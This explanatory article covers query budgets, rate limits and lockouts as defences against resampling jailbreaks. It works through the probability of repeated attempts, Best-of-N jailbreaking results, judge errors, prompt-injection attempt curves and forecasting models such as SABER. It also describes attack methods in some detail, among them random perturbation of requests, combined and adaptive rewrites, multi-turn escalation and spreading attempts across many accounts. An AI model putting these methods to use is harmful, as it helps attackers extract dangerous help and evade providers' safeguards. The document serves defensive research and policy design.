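# Query budgets and rate limits as defenses against repeated attempts to get past AI refusals

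## How a refusal can fail by chance, and what a query limit restricts

Query budgets and rate limits cap how many requests a user may send to a computer system. Websites use them to slow down password guessing and to keep floods of traffic off their servers. Companies that sell access to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use them to share out computing capacity and to limit misuse. The caps may also help against resampling attacks, a problem peculiar to these models, in which someone sends one harmful request many times, unchanged or with small random changes, until the model complies. These attacks can work because chance plays a part in every answer, so a model that refuses a request once may comply when it is sent again. Whether a cap can stop them depends mostly on the chance that a single attempt succeeds and the number of attempts one attacker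 can make, neither of which the provider fully controls.

### How a model samples its answer

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, as a primer from the University of New Mexico explains, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The software adds that token to the text and repeats the step. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as a branching tree in which each possible answer is one path. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of the tokens along its path.

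Temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. The model gives each token a raw score, and the software divides the scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, according to the programming tutorial site Real Python. At temperature T, a token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T). Suppose only two openings were possible, one leading to a refusal and one to a compliant answer, and the refusal scored 5 points higher. The compliant opening would come up about once in 150 draws at temperature 1, once in 22,000 at 0.5, and once in 13 at 2. At temperature 0 the software always takes the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding), so the compliant opening should never appear.

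In practice, answers vary even then. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, researchers asked a large Qwen model one harmless question 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions slightly changes the result. That order depends on how many other users' requests the server is processing in the same batch. All 1,000 answers agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 8 of them continued with a different word from the rest. When the researchers made the arithmetic independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* also traces this kind of divergence to rounding, and finds it especially pronounced in reasoning models, which write out long working before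 they answer.

A provider could therefore remove the randomness, at some loss of speed, so that identical requests always got identical answers. But an attacker could still get a new draw by trivially rewording the request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that even innocent rewordings can shift the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Some providers have instead fixed the temperature at its ordinary value. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide* for developers using Claude, Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 reject any request that changes the default temperature. This prevents attackers from raising the temperature, but also prevents cautious customers from lowering it.

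### Where refusals come from

A refusal is a decision by the model or a separate filter not to answer a request judged harmful. Developers train the model to decline such requests, which shifts probability toward paths in the tree that end in a refusal. They also add classifiers, smaller AI systems that read the request and the answer as it is generated and can block either. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes both layers for one of the company's strongest models, along with a third in which staff analyze patterns of misuse after the fact. The company acknowledges that making any model fully robust is probably impossible.

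Training makes compliant responses unlikely but not impossible. Kapoor and colleagues gave four small downloadable models 100 harmful requests without using any attack. Under greedy decoding, all four models refused every request, so an ordinary safety test would have scored them equally. The researchers then traced the more likely possible responses to each request and added up the probabilities of the harmful ones. They got 0.4% for two Qwen models and 21% for a Mistral model. These figures are estimates because the method omits unlikely responses, cuts answers off at a fixed length and uses an automatic judge to assess harm, but these limitations are unlikely to explain a fiftyfold difference.

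The answers themselves vary in the same way. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models, five times each at several temperatures, and had another model label every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. At temperature 0, the label changed at least once for 5% to 12% of the requests, depending on the model; at temperature 1, it did so for 13% to 24%. Some of this variation comes from the labeling model, which is occasionally inconsistent too. Labels changed far more often for requests for copyrighted text than for the rest, and rarely for requests about self-harm, so the averages probably overstate how often a model's answers vary on the most serious requests.

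Filters reduce the chance of success further, but they can also fail by chance. If a model complies with a given request 1% of the time and a filter on its answers catches 99% of the compliant ones, one attempt in 10,000 gets through. Multiplying the rates works for a filter that reads answers because the answers differ between attempts. A filter that reads only the request receives nearly the same text each time, so it tends to block every repetition or none.

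### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The per-query success rate, p, is the chance that one attempt at a given harmful request gets a compliant answer. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) defines the equivalent quantity for a model on its own as the total probability of all the harmful answers the model could give to one request. The value of p depends on the test used to decide whether an answer is harmful. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) asked a model 50 harmful requests 100 times each. A crude keyword check found at least one success for all 50 requests, while a stricter AI judge found one for only half.

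The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − p. If attempts are independent, the chance that k of them all fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, and so

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1%, an attacker who makes 90 attempts has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once, an example Nguyen and colleagues also use. If p is 0.01%, 100 attempts give only about a 1% chance. While the overall chance is small, it is close to the number of attempts, k, times p, so doubling the attempts roughly doubles it. As the overall chance grows, each further attempt adds less. After 1/p attempts, which is 100 in the first case and 10,000 in the second, it reaches about 63%.

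A provider that wants to set a limit needs the formula the other way round. It chooses a risk e that it will tolerate, sets 1 − (1 − p)^k equal to e, and solves for the number of attempts:

k = ln(1 − e) / ln(1 − p).

When e and p are both small, this is roughly e/p. For any tolerated risk larger than p, this approximation is cautious because it gives a slightly lower limit than the exact formula. The exact limits, rounded down to whole attempts, are as follows.

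| Per-query success rate p | Attempts allowed for a 1% risk | For a 10% risk | For a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 68 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 105 | 692 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1,053 | 6,931 |

In the top left cell, one attempt in a hundred succeeds, so a provider that tolerates a 1% risk can allow only one attempt. A query limit is useful only once training and filters have made p small, because it restricts the number of attempts, k, but doesn't change the chance that each one succeeds.

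The formula assumes that every attempt starts in a new conversation and that nobody changes the model or its filters between attempts. It also applies to one request at a time, because requests differ in difficulty and an average p across many of them gives the wrong curve. A limit on each attacker also does not cap the total number of harmful answers. Angell and colleagues point out that a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, produce one such answer a day on average, even if every query comes from a different person.

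### Rate limits, budgets and lockouts

Three kinds of restriction are easily confused. A rate limit caps queries per unit of time, and the allowance refills. A query budget, B, caps the total number of counted attempts and does not refill by itself. A lockout occurs when the budget runs out and the provider suspends the account, or some of its functions, either permanently or until a person reviews the case.

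Customers of AI companies usually face rate limits. Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the company's page for paying developers, describes an allowance that refills continuously up to a maximum. Its standard limits start at 1,000 requests a minute for each customer organization, though new customers may begin lower. At that speed, 10,000 attempts take ten minutes. Anthropic also caps most customers' monthly spending, with caps starting at $500, and pauses access once they reach the cap. Because the allowance returns on the first of the next month, this cap is a rate limit with a long period rather than a budget. Neither limit depends on whether the model refused.

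Tightening the rate limit does not by itself solve the problem. If a provider allows 100 queries a day and p is 0.01%, an attacker has about a 1% chance of succeeding at least once on the first day, 7% within a week, 26% within 30 days, and 50% within ten weeks. Within a year, the attacker can make 36,500 attempts, and the chance rises to about 97%. To hold the risk to 1% over a year, the provider would have to allow only 100 queries a year, or about two a week, and few people would pay for that.

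Delay still has some value, because p may change within a year. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic had a new classifier ready 18 days after the US government restricted the model over that report, and the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. An attacker limited to 100 queries a day would have made 1,800 attempts in those 18 days, for a chance of about 16% at the same p. Slowing an attacker also gives people looking for patterns of misuse more time to notice. The extra time helps only if someone uses it to improve the safeguards or detect the attacker.

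### What to count, and what the count attaches to

A budget avoids the refilling problem but raises two design questions. One is which events to count. Counting every query is simple and very hard to get around, but it doesn't distinguish an attacker from a busy customer. Most honest users would use up a lifetime budget of 100 queries within days.

Counting only refused queries is far gentler on users than counting every query, and in principle it limits a resampling attack just as well. Each failed attempt is a refusal and so adds one strike, a strike being one event counted against the budget. The attacker still gets at most B attempts before the lockout, and the chance of success is still 1 − (1 − p)^B. The difficulty is recognizing refusals. When one of Anthropic's classifiers declines a request, the reply carries a machine-readable label and usually a category such as cyber or biology,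 according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. A refusal that the model writes in its own words has no such label, so the provider needs another program to detect it. Partial answers are even harder to handle. They made up about 11% of the replies Larsen collected from one Llama model, and it is far from obvious whether each should count as a full strike, half a strike or none.

Refusals also affect people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers on Fable 5 to block many requests that are probably benign, so a security engineer could collect strikes in an ordinary day's work. This is a reason to weight each query by how suspicious it looks. Anthropic's billing rules already do something roughly similar. To disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, the company charges for refusals in three categories where it has measured few false alarms,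 including biology, even when the model has produced no output. It does not charge for refusals without output in the cyber category. A provider could similarly give strikes full weight in categories with few false alarms and partial weight in others, though the budget's reliability would then depend on the accuracy of the suspicion scores.

The provider must also decide whether to count queries by account or by person. The account is the natural unit, and Anthropic uses it for its ordinary limits, which apply to organizations, each in effect one large account. But one attacker can open many accounts. At p = 0.01%, a budget of 100 queries limits each account to a 1% chance of success, while an attacker with 100 accounts gets 10,000 attempts and a 63% chance. Counting queries per verified person would close that gap, but providers often cannot verify people at present. When the US government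 barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The remaining option is to count attempts at each harmful goal across all accounts, so that an attacker gains nothing by opening more of them. This requires a stateful monitor, a safeguard that evaluates each request together with earlier ones, and the monitor has to recognize the same goal under different wording. But because all users would share one budget for each goal, curious users and safety testers could exhaust it without any attacker being involved, and the provider would then have to decide whom to lock out.

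A query budget works only if every query goes through a server that can count it. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's parameters, so an attacker can sample from the model on private hardware, where nobody else can count the attempts. No budget applies there, and only p and the price of computing limit the attacker.

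## Experiments that repeat refused requests

To set a query limit, a provider needs an estimate of p, which it can get only by resending refused requests and counting how often the model answers. Researchers usually report the attack success rate at N attempts (ASR@N), which is the share of a set of harmful requests that the model answers at least once in N attempts. These experiments are hard to interpret largely because ASR@N describes a set of requests, while p describes a single request.

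### Best-of-N jailbreaking

The usual starting point is an experiment that Hughes, Price and colleagues reported in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (December 2024). Jailbreaking means getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. They took 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and made up to 10,000 copies of each, with small random changes that left the request readable. They sent the copies to several leading models at temperature 1 until another model marked an answer as harmful, then read every marked answer themselves.

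GPT-4o answered 89% of the requests at least once, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 78%. When the researchers sent Sonnet each request once in its original wording, it answered one of the 159 (0.6%). The table gives the share answered after fewer attempts. Hughes and colleagues calculated those values by reshuffling the attempts from one long run, not by repeating the attack.

| Model | 50 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
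|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 58% | 66% | 85% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 49% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34% | 41% | 63% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8% | 11% | 30% | 50% |

A limit of 100 attempts per request would have cut the success rate on Sonnet from 78% to 41%, which is still far too high. Halving the limit to 50 would have cut it only to 34%. The rule that half the attempts carry about half the risk applies to a single request with a small chance of success per attempt, and these requests differed enormously. If all 159 had shared the same chance, a success rate of 41% after 100 attempts would put it at about 0.5% per attempt, and 1,000 attempts would have succeeded on more than 99% of the requests. The actual figure was 63%. Some requests succeeded within a few attempts while others still failed after thousands, so a limit works well against the hard requests but hardly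 at all against the easy ones.

The number of attempts needed to get past a refusal seems to depend partly on the request itself. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by how many attempts each one took and compared the rankings between models. The correlations were typically 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 would mean identical rankings. These rankings cannot establish whether the hard requests were also the most dangerous ones.

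The attack was also cheap, but the paper's figure of $9 for 100 attempts on GPT-4o is ambiguous. The cost table in the appendix lists $8.66, which includes both GPT-4o's answers and the judge's verdicts. The table does not show whether this paid for 100 attempts at one request or at each of the 159 requests, so the price per request was either about $9 or about 5 cents.

### Repeating a request and rewording it

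Best-of-N jailbreaking combines random changes to the request with random sampling of the answer. To separate the two effects, the researchers sent 159 requests 500 times each, unchanged. At temperature 0, repetition barely raised the success rate on any model except Gemini 1.5 Pro. At temperature 1 it worked, but much less well than sending altered copies. On the strongest model from each of three companies, sending 500 altered copies of each request succeeded for between 24% and 68% of the requests. That was 3.5 times the rate for unchanged copies on two of the models and 22 times on the third, so plain repetition must have succeeded for somewhere between 3% and 19% of the requests.

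They also tested the reverse, keeping the random changes and setting the temperature to 0. The success rate after 10,000 attempts fell by less than one percentage point on Claude 3 Opus and by 28 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the other text models in between. A provider that removed all randomness on its side would therefore still have been vulnerable to most of the successful attacks.

The altered copies that worked did not work reliably either. When Hughes and colleagues sent each successful copy another 100 times at temperature 1, it produced a harmful answer again only about 20% of the time across text, images and speech. For text alone the average was about 30%, ranging from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A lucky change of wording thus raises p, often by a large factor, but each try still depends on chance in the sampling. The first success usually takes the most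 tries. If a copy works 30% of the time, five more tries give an 83% chance of another harmful answer.

The researchers looked for a pattern in the changes that worked and found none related to the content of the request. The models could not tell successful copies from unsuccessful ones when shown lists of both. A defender is therefore unlikely to predict which copies will get through, although a filter could flag any heavily altered text as suspicious because it looks strange.

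These controls help estimate the effect of a simple defense, in which the provider stores each refusal and returns it whenever the same request comes back. Hughes and colleagues did not test this defense, but sending unchanged requests at temperature 0 comes close to it because the model gives nearly the same answer every time. The defense would remove most of the 3% to 19% success rate that plain repetition achieved at temperature 1. It would not stop altered copies, because each one is a new request with no stored refusal.

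A provider could match requests more loosely, by ignoring superficial differences or comparing meanings. This would catch the small random changes in this experiment and some rewordings. But the looser the match, the more often someone with a legitimate question would receive a refusal stored for a different request. Storing refusals also makes mistakes permanent, because an honest user can no longer get past a wrong refusal by asking again.

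### Errors that grow with repetition

Hughes and colleagues had good reason to read the marked answers themselves, because an automated judge sometimes accepts a useless answer or even a refusal. Each further attempt is another opportunity for this error.

The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues shows how much measured success can depend on the choice of judge. They sent 50 harmful requests, without changing the wording, to Llama 2, a small open-weight model from 2023. The temperature was 0.8, the default of the software that ran it. With one answer per request, none of their three judging methods recorded a success. With 100 answers per request, a keyword check recorded success for 100% of the requests, a trained classifier for 80%, and a stricter AI judge for 50%. The keyword check accepts any answer without a stock refusal phrase. An informal reading by hand put the figure at about 42%.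 Some answers were incoherent passages that merely contained words from the request.

Even 42% is a large increase from zero, and it required no attack technique. However, the result is better evidence about judges than about models. It comes from a single run on a weak model, so it is a poor guide to how often a current product would comply.

If the judge's mistakes are independent, the inflation follows the same formula as real success, with the judge's error rate on failed answers in place of p. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a judge that is wrong about 1% of failed answers. Even if the model never complied, this judge would count 39.5% of the requests as broken after 50 attempts per request, and 63% after 100. That error rate may well be acceptable for a test with one attempt per request, but if the true p is 0.01%, false successes outnumber real ones by about 100 to 1. Real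 judges tend to repeat the same mistake on similar answers, so false successes still accumulate with more attempts, but more slowly than the formula predicts.

Hughes and colleagues reduced this error by discarding very short answers and answers that mostly repeated the request, before checking the rest by hand. The check introduced a smaller error that undercounted successes. Their program stopped working on a request once the judge accepted an answer, so if the human reader then rejected that answer, the request counted as unbroken even though further attempts might have broken it. But the researchers counted an answer as a success if it gave any relevant information, even if it was incomplete, so their percentages are closer to the share of requests on which the model gave some help than to the share on which it gave everything an attacker would need.

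Attackers have to judge answers too. They can test a computer program by running it, but with a difficult laboratory procedure they have to tell a correct answer from a confidently worded wrong one, and a person who needs the model's help may not know enough to do that. If one answer in 10,000 is useful and one in 100 only looks useful, the attacker collects about 100 plausible but worthless answers for each useful one and has no easy way to sort them. Repetition should therefore work best where answers are easy to check. A second model, perhaps an open-weight one, can give some help with the checking, but it will also make mistakes.

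Testing too few answers can lead researchers to underestimate how often attacks succeed. They had usually judged a single deterministic answer. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, added repeated sampling to several existing attacks on four open-weight models. Success rates rose by up to 37 percentage points for the same amount of computing.

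### Refusals in the models of 2026

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are now several generations old. Newer tests of refusals mostly use attackers that learn from each refusal, so they measure something slightly different from what resampling tests measure.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, published in June 2026 by the Italian research institute AI4I, tested Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests. The test used four families of automated attack and hundreds of thousands of attempts, and every apparent success was independently judged a second time. Almost all confirmed successes came from attacks in which another model rewrote the request after each refusal and tried again. Fixed disguises, which do not adapt to the model's replies, had a confirmed success rate of at most 0.2% in about 50,000 attempts against each model.

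AI4I found that successful rewrites of refused requests usually came in the first one or two rounds, and that further rounds added little. A query budget that locked an account after five refusals would not have stopped most of them. A limit that strict would already be hard on honest users, so only better training and filters can deal with requests that get through this early.

The poor results of the fixed disguises suggest that blind repetition works less well than it did in 2024, but it is hard to tell how much less, because AI4I used different requests and alterations from Hughes and colleagues. A search of only a few rounds also provides very little information about rare failures. If each attempt had a 0.01% chance of getting a harmful answer, a search of ten attempts would find one about once in a thousand searches, whereas an attacker with 10,000 attempts would probably get one.

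OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, includes a measure close to the one needed to set a query limit. Other models attacked Astra in conversation, adjusting their approach as they went. For a budget of n attempts, Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI had not used these attackers in Astra's training, which makes the test more demanding. OpenAI plotted the results against the number of attempts and described them in the text only as an improvement over earlier models. It ran the test without the product's classifiers and other safeguards, so an attacker would find the real service harder to break.

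Safeguards can also differ between versions of the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), also from September, describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two versions of one model. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has additional safeguards in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. In those areas, a p measured on one version may not hold for the other, so each would need its own test and limit.

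What counts as one attempt also matters. In *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the network company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested closed models with both single messages and longer conversations, and the two tests ranked the models differently. A model that refuses a request in a single message may comply over several turns. The formula for repeated attempts assumes that each attempt is independent, so it could apply to whole conversations but not to the messages within them, where each reply depends on what came before. A provider that counts conversations instead of messages would count a persistent attacker's many tries within one conversation as a single attempt.

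### Attempt curves for prompt injection

Most published figures for success after 1, 10 or 100 attempts are for a different attack, prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will read while working for somebody else, such as an email or a web page. The attack succeeds if the model follows the hidden instructions, for example by sending private files to a stranger. These attacks don't involve a refused request, so the figures can't be used to estimate p for harmful requests. They do show how repetition affects a safeguard that fails only some of the time.

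The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. VentureBeat covers Anthropic's own February 2026 figures for the next version, Claude Opus 4.6. The newest figures come from OpenAI's system card, which reports a Gray Swan test of GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests differ, so only rows from the same test are directly comparable.

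| Model | Test | First attempt | After more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen, with safeguards | – | 57.1% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no safeguards | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | – | 27.0% after 15 |
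| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | – | 8.5% after 15 |

The Decoder reports attack success rates as high as 92% against models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 in the benchmark that included Opus 4.5. That figure does not apply to the Gemini models Google has released since.

The Opus 4.5 row follows the same pattern as the results for refused requests. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, ten attempts would produce at least one success 38% of the time, and 100 attempts 99% of the time. The measured rates are 33.6% and 63%, so some of the attacks must have been much easier than others. For Opus 4.6, the task matters more than the number of attempts, since attacks succeeded most of the time when the model was using a computer screen but never in the coding test. Even so, for a single scenario with independent attempts, zero successes in 200 would still be compatible with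 a per-attempt success probability p of up to about 1.5% at the usual 95% confidence level.

Some of the attacks in these benchmarks come from public competitions, in which many people try to break the same models. *Insights from a Large-Scale Public Competition* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), written by staff from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the US and British government institutes for AI security, describes one on prompt injection. Competitions draw on human ingenuity, which automated tests lack. But their count of attempts per success averages over beginners and experts, and over first tries and attacks refined for days, so it may be far from the p of any one participant.

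The 1,810 attacks in the GPT-6 Astra test have a different bias. Gray Swan selected them from its competition rounds, so they are a severe test but do not represent what an average attacker would send. OpenAI also tested Astra with its own automated attacker. Astra resisted 99.79% of those queries, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor, which raised the average number of attempts per success from about 27 to about 480. The selected attacks still succeeded 8.5% of the time within 15 attempts, far more than the 3% or so that a uniform failure rate of 0.21% would give, so the number of attempts needed depends heavily on who is attacking.

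A query limit can count every request in a resampling attack against the attacker, because the attacker's own account sends them. In prompt injection, the victim's account sends the request and the attacker may not have an account, so counting strikes against the sending account would lock out the victim.

### Where real attackers differ

Nobody tried to stop Hughes and colleagues from repeating harmful requests. Their design allowed up to 1.6 million queries per model, nearly all of them open attempts at the same 159 harmful goals. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which also supplied computing credits. The team switched off an optional safety filter on the Gemini models, reasoning that an attacker would do the same. An ordinary customer who sent 10,000 versions of one harmful request might have lost the account long before finishing. The high success rates at 10,000 attempts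 therefore apply to a service without account enforcement, and don't show how far an attacker would get before a provider noticed.

Real attackers may also do better than the experiments suggest, because they can adapt to one target. The standard version of best-of-N jailbreaking succeeded for only 5% of the requests against Cygnet, a model that Gray Swan had protected with several defenses, but for 67% after Hughes and colleagues adjusted the attack to that model. Combining the random changes with a second technique cut the number of attempts needed on Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 28-fold. If a provider had allowed 280 attempts based on tests of the standard attack, an attacker using the combined method would have needed only about ten for the same result. A limit based on one known attack should therefore include a generous margin for attacks nobody has tested yet.

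The test requests also differ from what attackers usually want. Test sets such as HarmBench contain short, general requests, and ASR@N weights them equally, but an attacker usually has one specific aim and cares only about p for that aim. Many of the answers are available elsewhere, so a success in the experiment does not necessarily give anyone a new ability, while a single success on a rare and dangerous question could matter more than all the others together. Providers would need to measure p separately for the few kinds of request that worry them most, with judges who know the subject.

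None of these experiments measures how many times real attackers try before giving up. If most people stop after three refusals, a limit of 100 attempts will affect almost none of them, but an automated attack will use every attempt the provider allows. Only the providers' records could show how common each kind of attacker is.

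## Forecasting success over many attempts

Sending every harmful request to a model 10,000 times is expensive, and a provider would have to repeat the test whenever the model or its filters changed. Researchers have therefore tried to predict success over many attempts from tests with only a few. A provider could use such a forecast to set a query budget before an attack. The forecasts depend on how p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, varies across requests, and researchers disagree about its distribution among the hardest requests.

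### Why an average p misleads

The formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^N, holds for a single request but not for the average p of a set of requests. Suppose p is 18% for half the requests in a set and 0.01% for the other half. The average is about 9%, so the formula predicts that nearly every request will succeed within 100 attempts. The actual success rate would be about 50%, because almost all the easy requests would succeed within a few dozen attempts but only 1% of the hard ones would succeed within 100.

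The model answers the easy requests first, so the remaining ones are harder on average and the success rate rises more and more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined this effect in the data from the best-of-N experiment. For each request, the chance that every attempt would fail shrank exponentially, by the same factor with each attempt. Across the whole set, the share of unanswered requests shrank far more slowly, roughly as a power law, falling by the same factor each time the attempts doubled.

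Schaeffer and colleagues proved that this happens only if enough requests have a p close to zero. For a power law with exponent b, the density of requests at small p must be proportional to p^(b−1). A few very hard requests therefore determine the success rate after thousands of attempts. The proof also explains why Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, was an exception. Success against it rose faster than a power law because every request succeeded within the attempts allowed, so no very hard requests slowed the rise.

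Differences between rewordings of one request do not change the shape of the curve in this way. If an attacker picks a new random rewording for each attempt, every attempt has the same average chance of success, so the single-request formula holds with that average as p.

### The Beta model

Forecasting success for a set of requests requires a distribution for p. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1), and its average is α/(α+β). The parameter α controls how many requests have a p near zero, and β controls how many have a p near one.

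The share of requests still unanswered after N attempts is the average of (1 − p)^N over this distribution. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^N only changes β to β + N, so the average has an exact solution:

1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] × [Γ(β+N)/Γ(α+β+N)].

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. As N grows, the second ratio approaches N^(−α), which gives the approximation

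ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] N^(−α).

Doubling the attempts thus multiplies the unanswered share by 2^(−α). The smaller α is, the more very hard requests there are and the more slowly success grows. (One remark in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the formula is clear.)

Feng and colleagues used α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation, which gives an average p of about 9%. The table compares a set of requests with these values to one in which every request has a p of exactly 9%.

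| Attempts per request | Success if p follows Beta(0.4, 4) | Success if every p is 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 16% | 17% |
| 3 | 21% | 25% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 89% | over 99.9% |

To keep success below 20%, a provider could allow only two attempts in either case, because the success rate over the first few attempts depends almost entirely on the average p. The hard requests make a difference only later. To keep success below 90%, the provider could allow about 1,170 attempts under the Beta distribution but only 24 if every p were 9%.

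Even the limit of two attempts works better against some requests than others. About a tenth of the requests in the Beta example have a p above 26%, and two attempts at any of these have at least a 45% chance of producing a success. If the request that most worries the provider is one of them, the average success rate of 16% understates the risk.

The approximation is also unreliable at low limits. It gives 33% after 10 attempts instead of 41%, and a negative number after one. Feng and colleagues correct this by replacing N with N + β + (α−1)/2, which gives 41% for 10 attempts. A provider considering a limit of a few attempts should use this correction or the exact formula.

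Under the Beta distribution, the expected chance that the next attempt succeeds after n failures is α/(α+β+n). In the example, this chance starts at 9% and falls to 2.8% after 10 failures and 0.4% after 100. It falls because the failures indicate that the request is probably one of the hard ones, not because the later attempts are any worse than the first.

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

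Feng and colleagues turned the model into a forecasting method called SABER. It sends each request n times, counts the successes, and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. The main version then starts from the measured success rate and extends it:

unanswered share after N attempts = unanswered share after n attempts × (n/N)^α.

The researchers tested SABER's predictions on the 159 requests from the best-of-N experiment, with GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as target models. They used three kinds of attack: random changes to the letters, strings of text generated by a trained model, and rewrites by another trained model. With two judges, this made twelve combinations. For each combination, the researchers collected 10,000 attempts per request, gave SABER a random 100 of them, and compared its prediction for 1,000 attempts with the measured result. The mean error was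 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline.

The baseline is easy to beat because it treats each request's observed success rate as its true p. A request with no success in 100 attempts gets a p of zero, and a request with one or more successes gets at least 1%, which makes success within 1,000 attempts almost certain. The baseline therefore predicts almost no new successes after the first 100 attempts, and its error of 12 points is roughly the growth that occurred. Still, SABER's error of 1.66 points is small, and it rose only to about 2.9 points with 40 requests instead of 159.

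SABER's largest error was about 6 percentage points. For random letter changes against GPT-4.1-mini under one of the judges, it predicted a success rate of 82.5%, and the measured rate was 88.6%. It tends to underestimate the success rate, which is more dangerous for a provider than overestimating it. Nine of the twelve combinations passed a separate check of whether the Beta distribution fitted the data. The other three had borderline results or too many requests that almost always failed or almost always succeeded.

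The fitted values of α ranged from 0.15 to 1.44, so attacks differ greatly in how much they gain from repetition. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random letter changes did worse than the generated strings on the first attempt but overtook them by the fifteenth. A safety test with one attempt per request would have made the generated strings look like the greater threat.

These tests covered models that were fairly easy to break. In every combination, at least 72% of the requests succeeded within 1,000 attempts. A provider would most need a forecast for a model that refuses nearly everything, but testing that model might produce only a handful of successes from which to estimate α and β. It would also be hard to tell whether a request that never succeeded had a tiny p or a p of zero. Feng and colleagues allow for requests that can never succeed by adding a group with p equal to zero, which makes the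 predicted success rate level off below 100%. However, a provider would have to estimate the size of that group from the same scarce data.

### The dispute over the curve's shape

Hughes and colleagues had already made forecasts without assuming a distribution for p. When they plotted the negative logarithm of the success rate against the number of attempts on logarithmic scales, it fell along a nearly straight line, which corresponds to the power law −log(ASR@N) = aN^(−b). When success is close to 100%, the left side nearly equals the unanswered share, so the formula agrees with the Beta model, with b corresponding to α. They fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. The predictions were too low for the models that were easiest to break. For GPT-4o, success also rose slightly faster than the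 power law implies.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) shows that straight-line fits also have statistical weaknesses. The points along the curve all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are much more precise than others. A pattern that dominates the first hundred attempts may also fade later. Some of the lines Kazdan and colleagues fitted directly to the success rate predicted rates above 100%, which the formula Hughes and colleagues used cannot do. Kazdan and colleagues instead fitted a Beta distribution to the counts of successes, much as SABER does, and made more of their test attempts on requests that had rarely succeeded, because hard requests shape the far end of the curve and extra attempts at easy ones add very little information to the forecast.

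Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, reported that the unanswered share can fall exponentially with the number of attempts instead of following the power law. They compared ordinary harmful requests with requests to which an attack program had added a string of text it had generated for the attack. They call this prompt injection, although that term usually describes hidden instructions, and here the attacker adds the string to their own request. The unanswered share after k attempts fell roughly as k^(−ν) without the string and as k^(−ν) e^(−μk) with it, which is eventually much faster.

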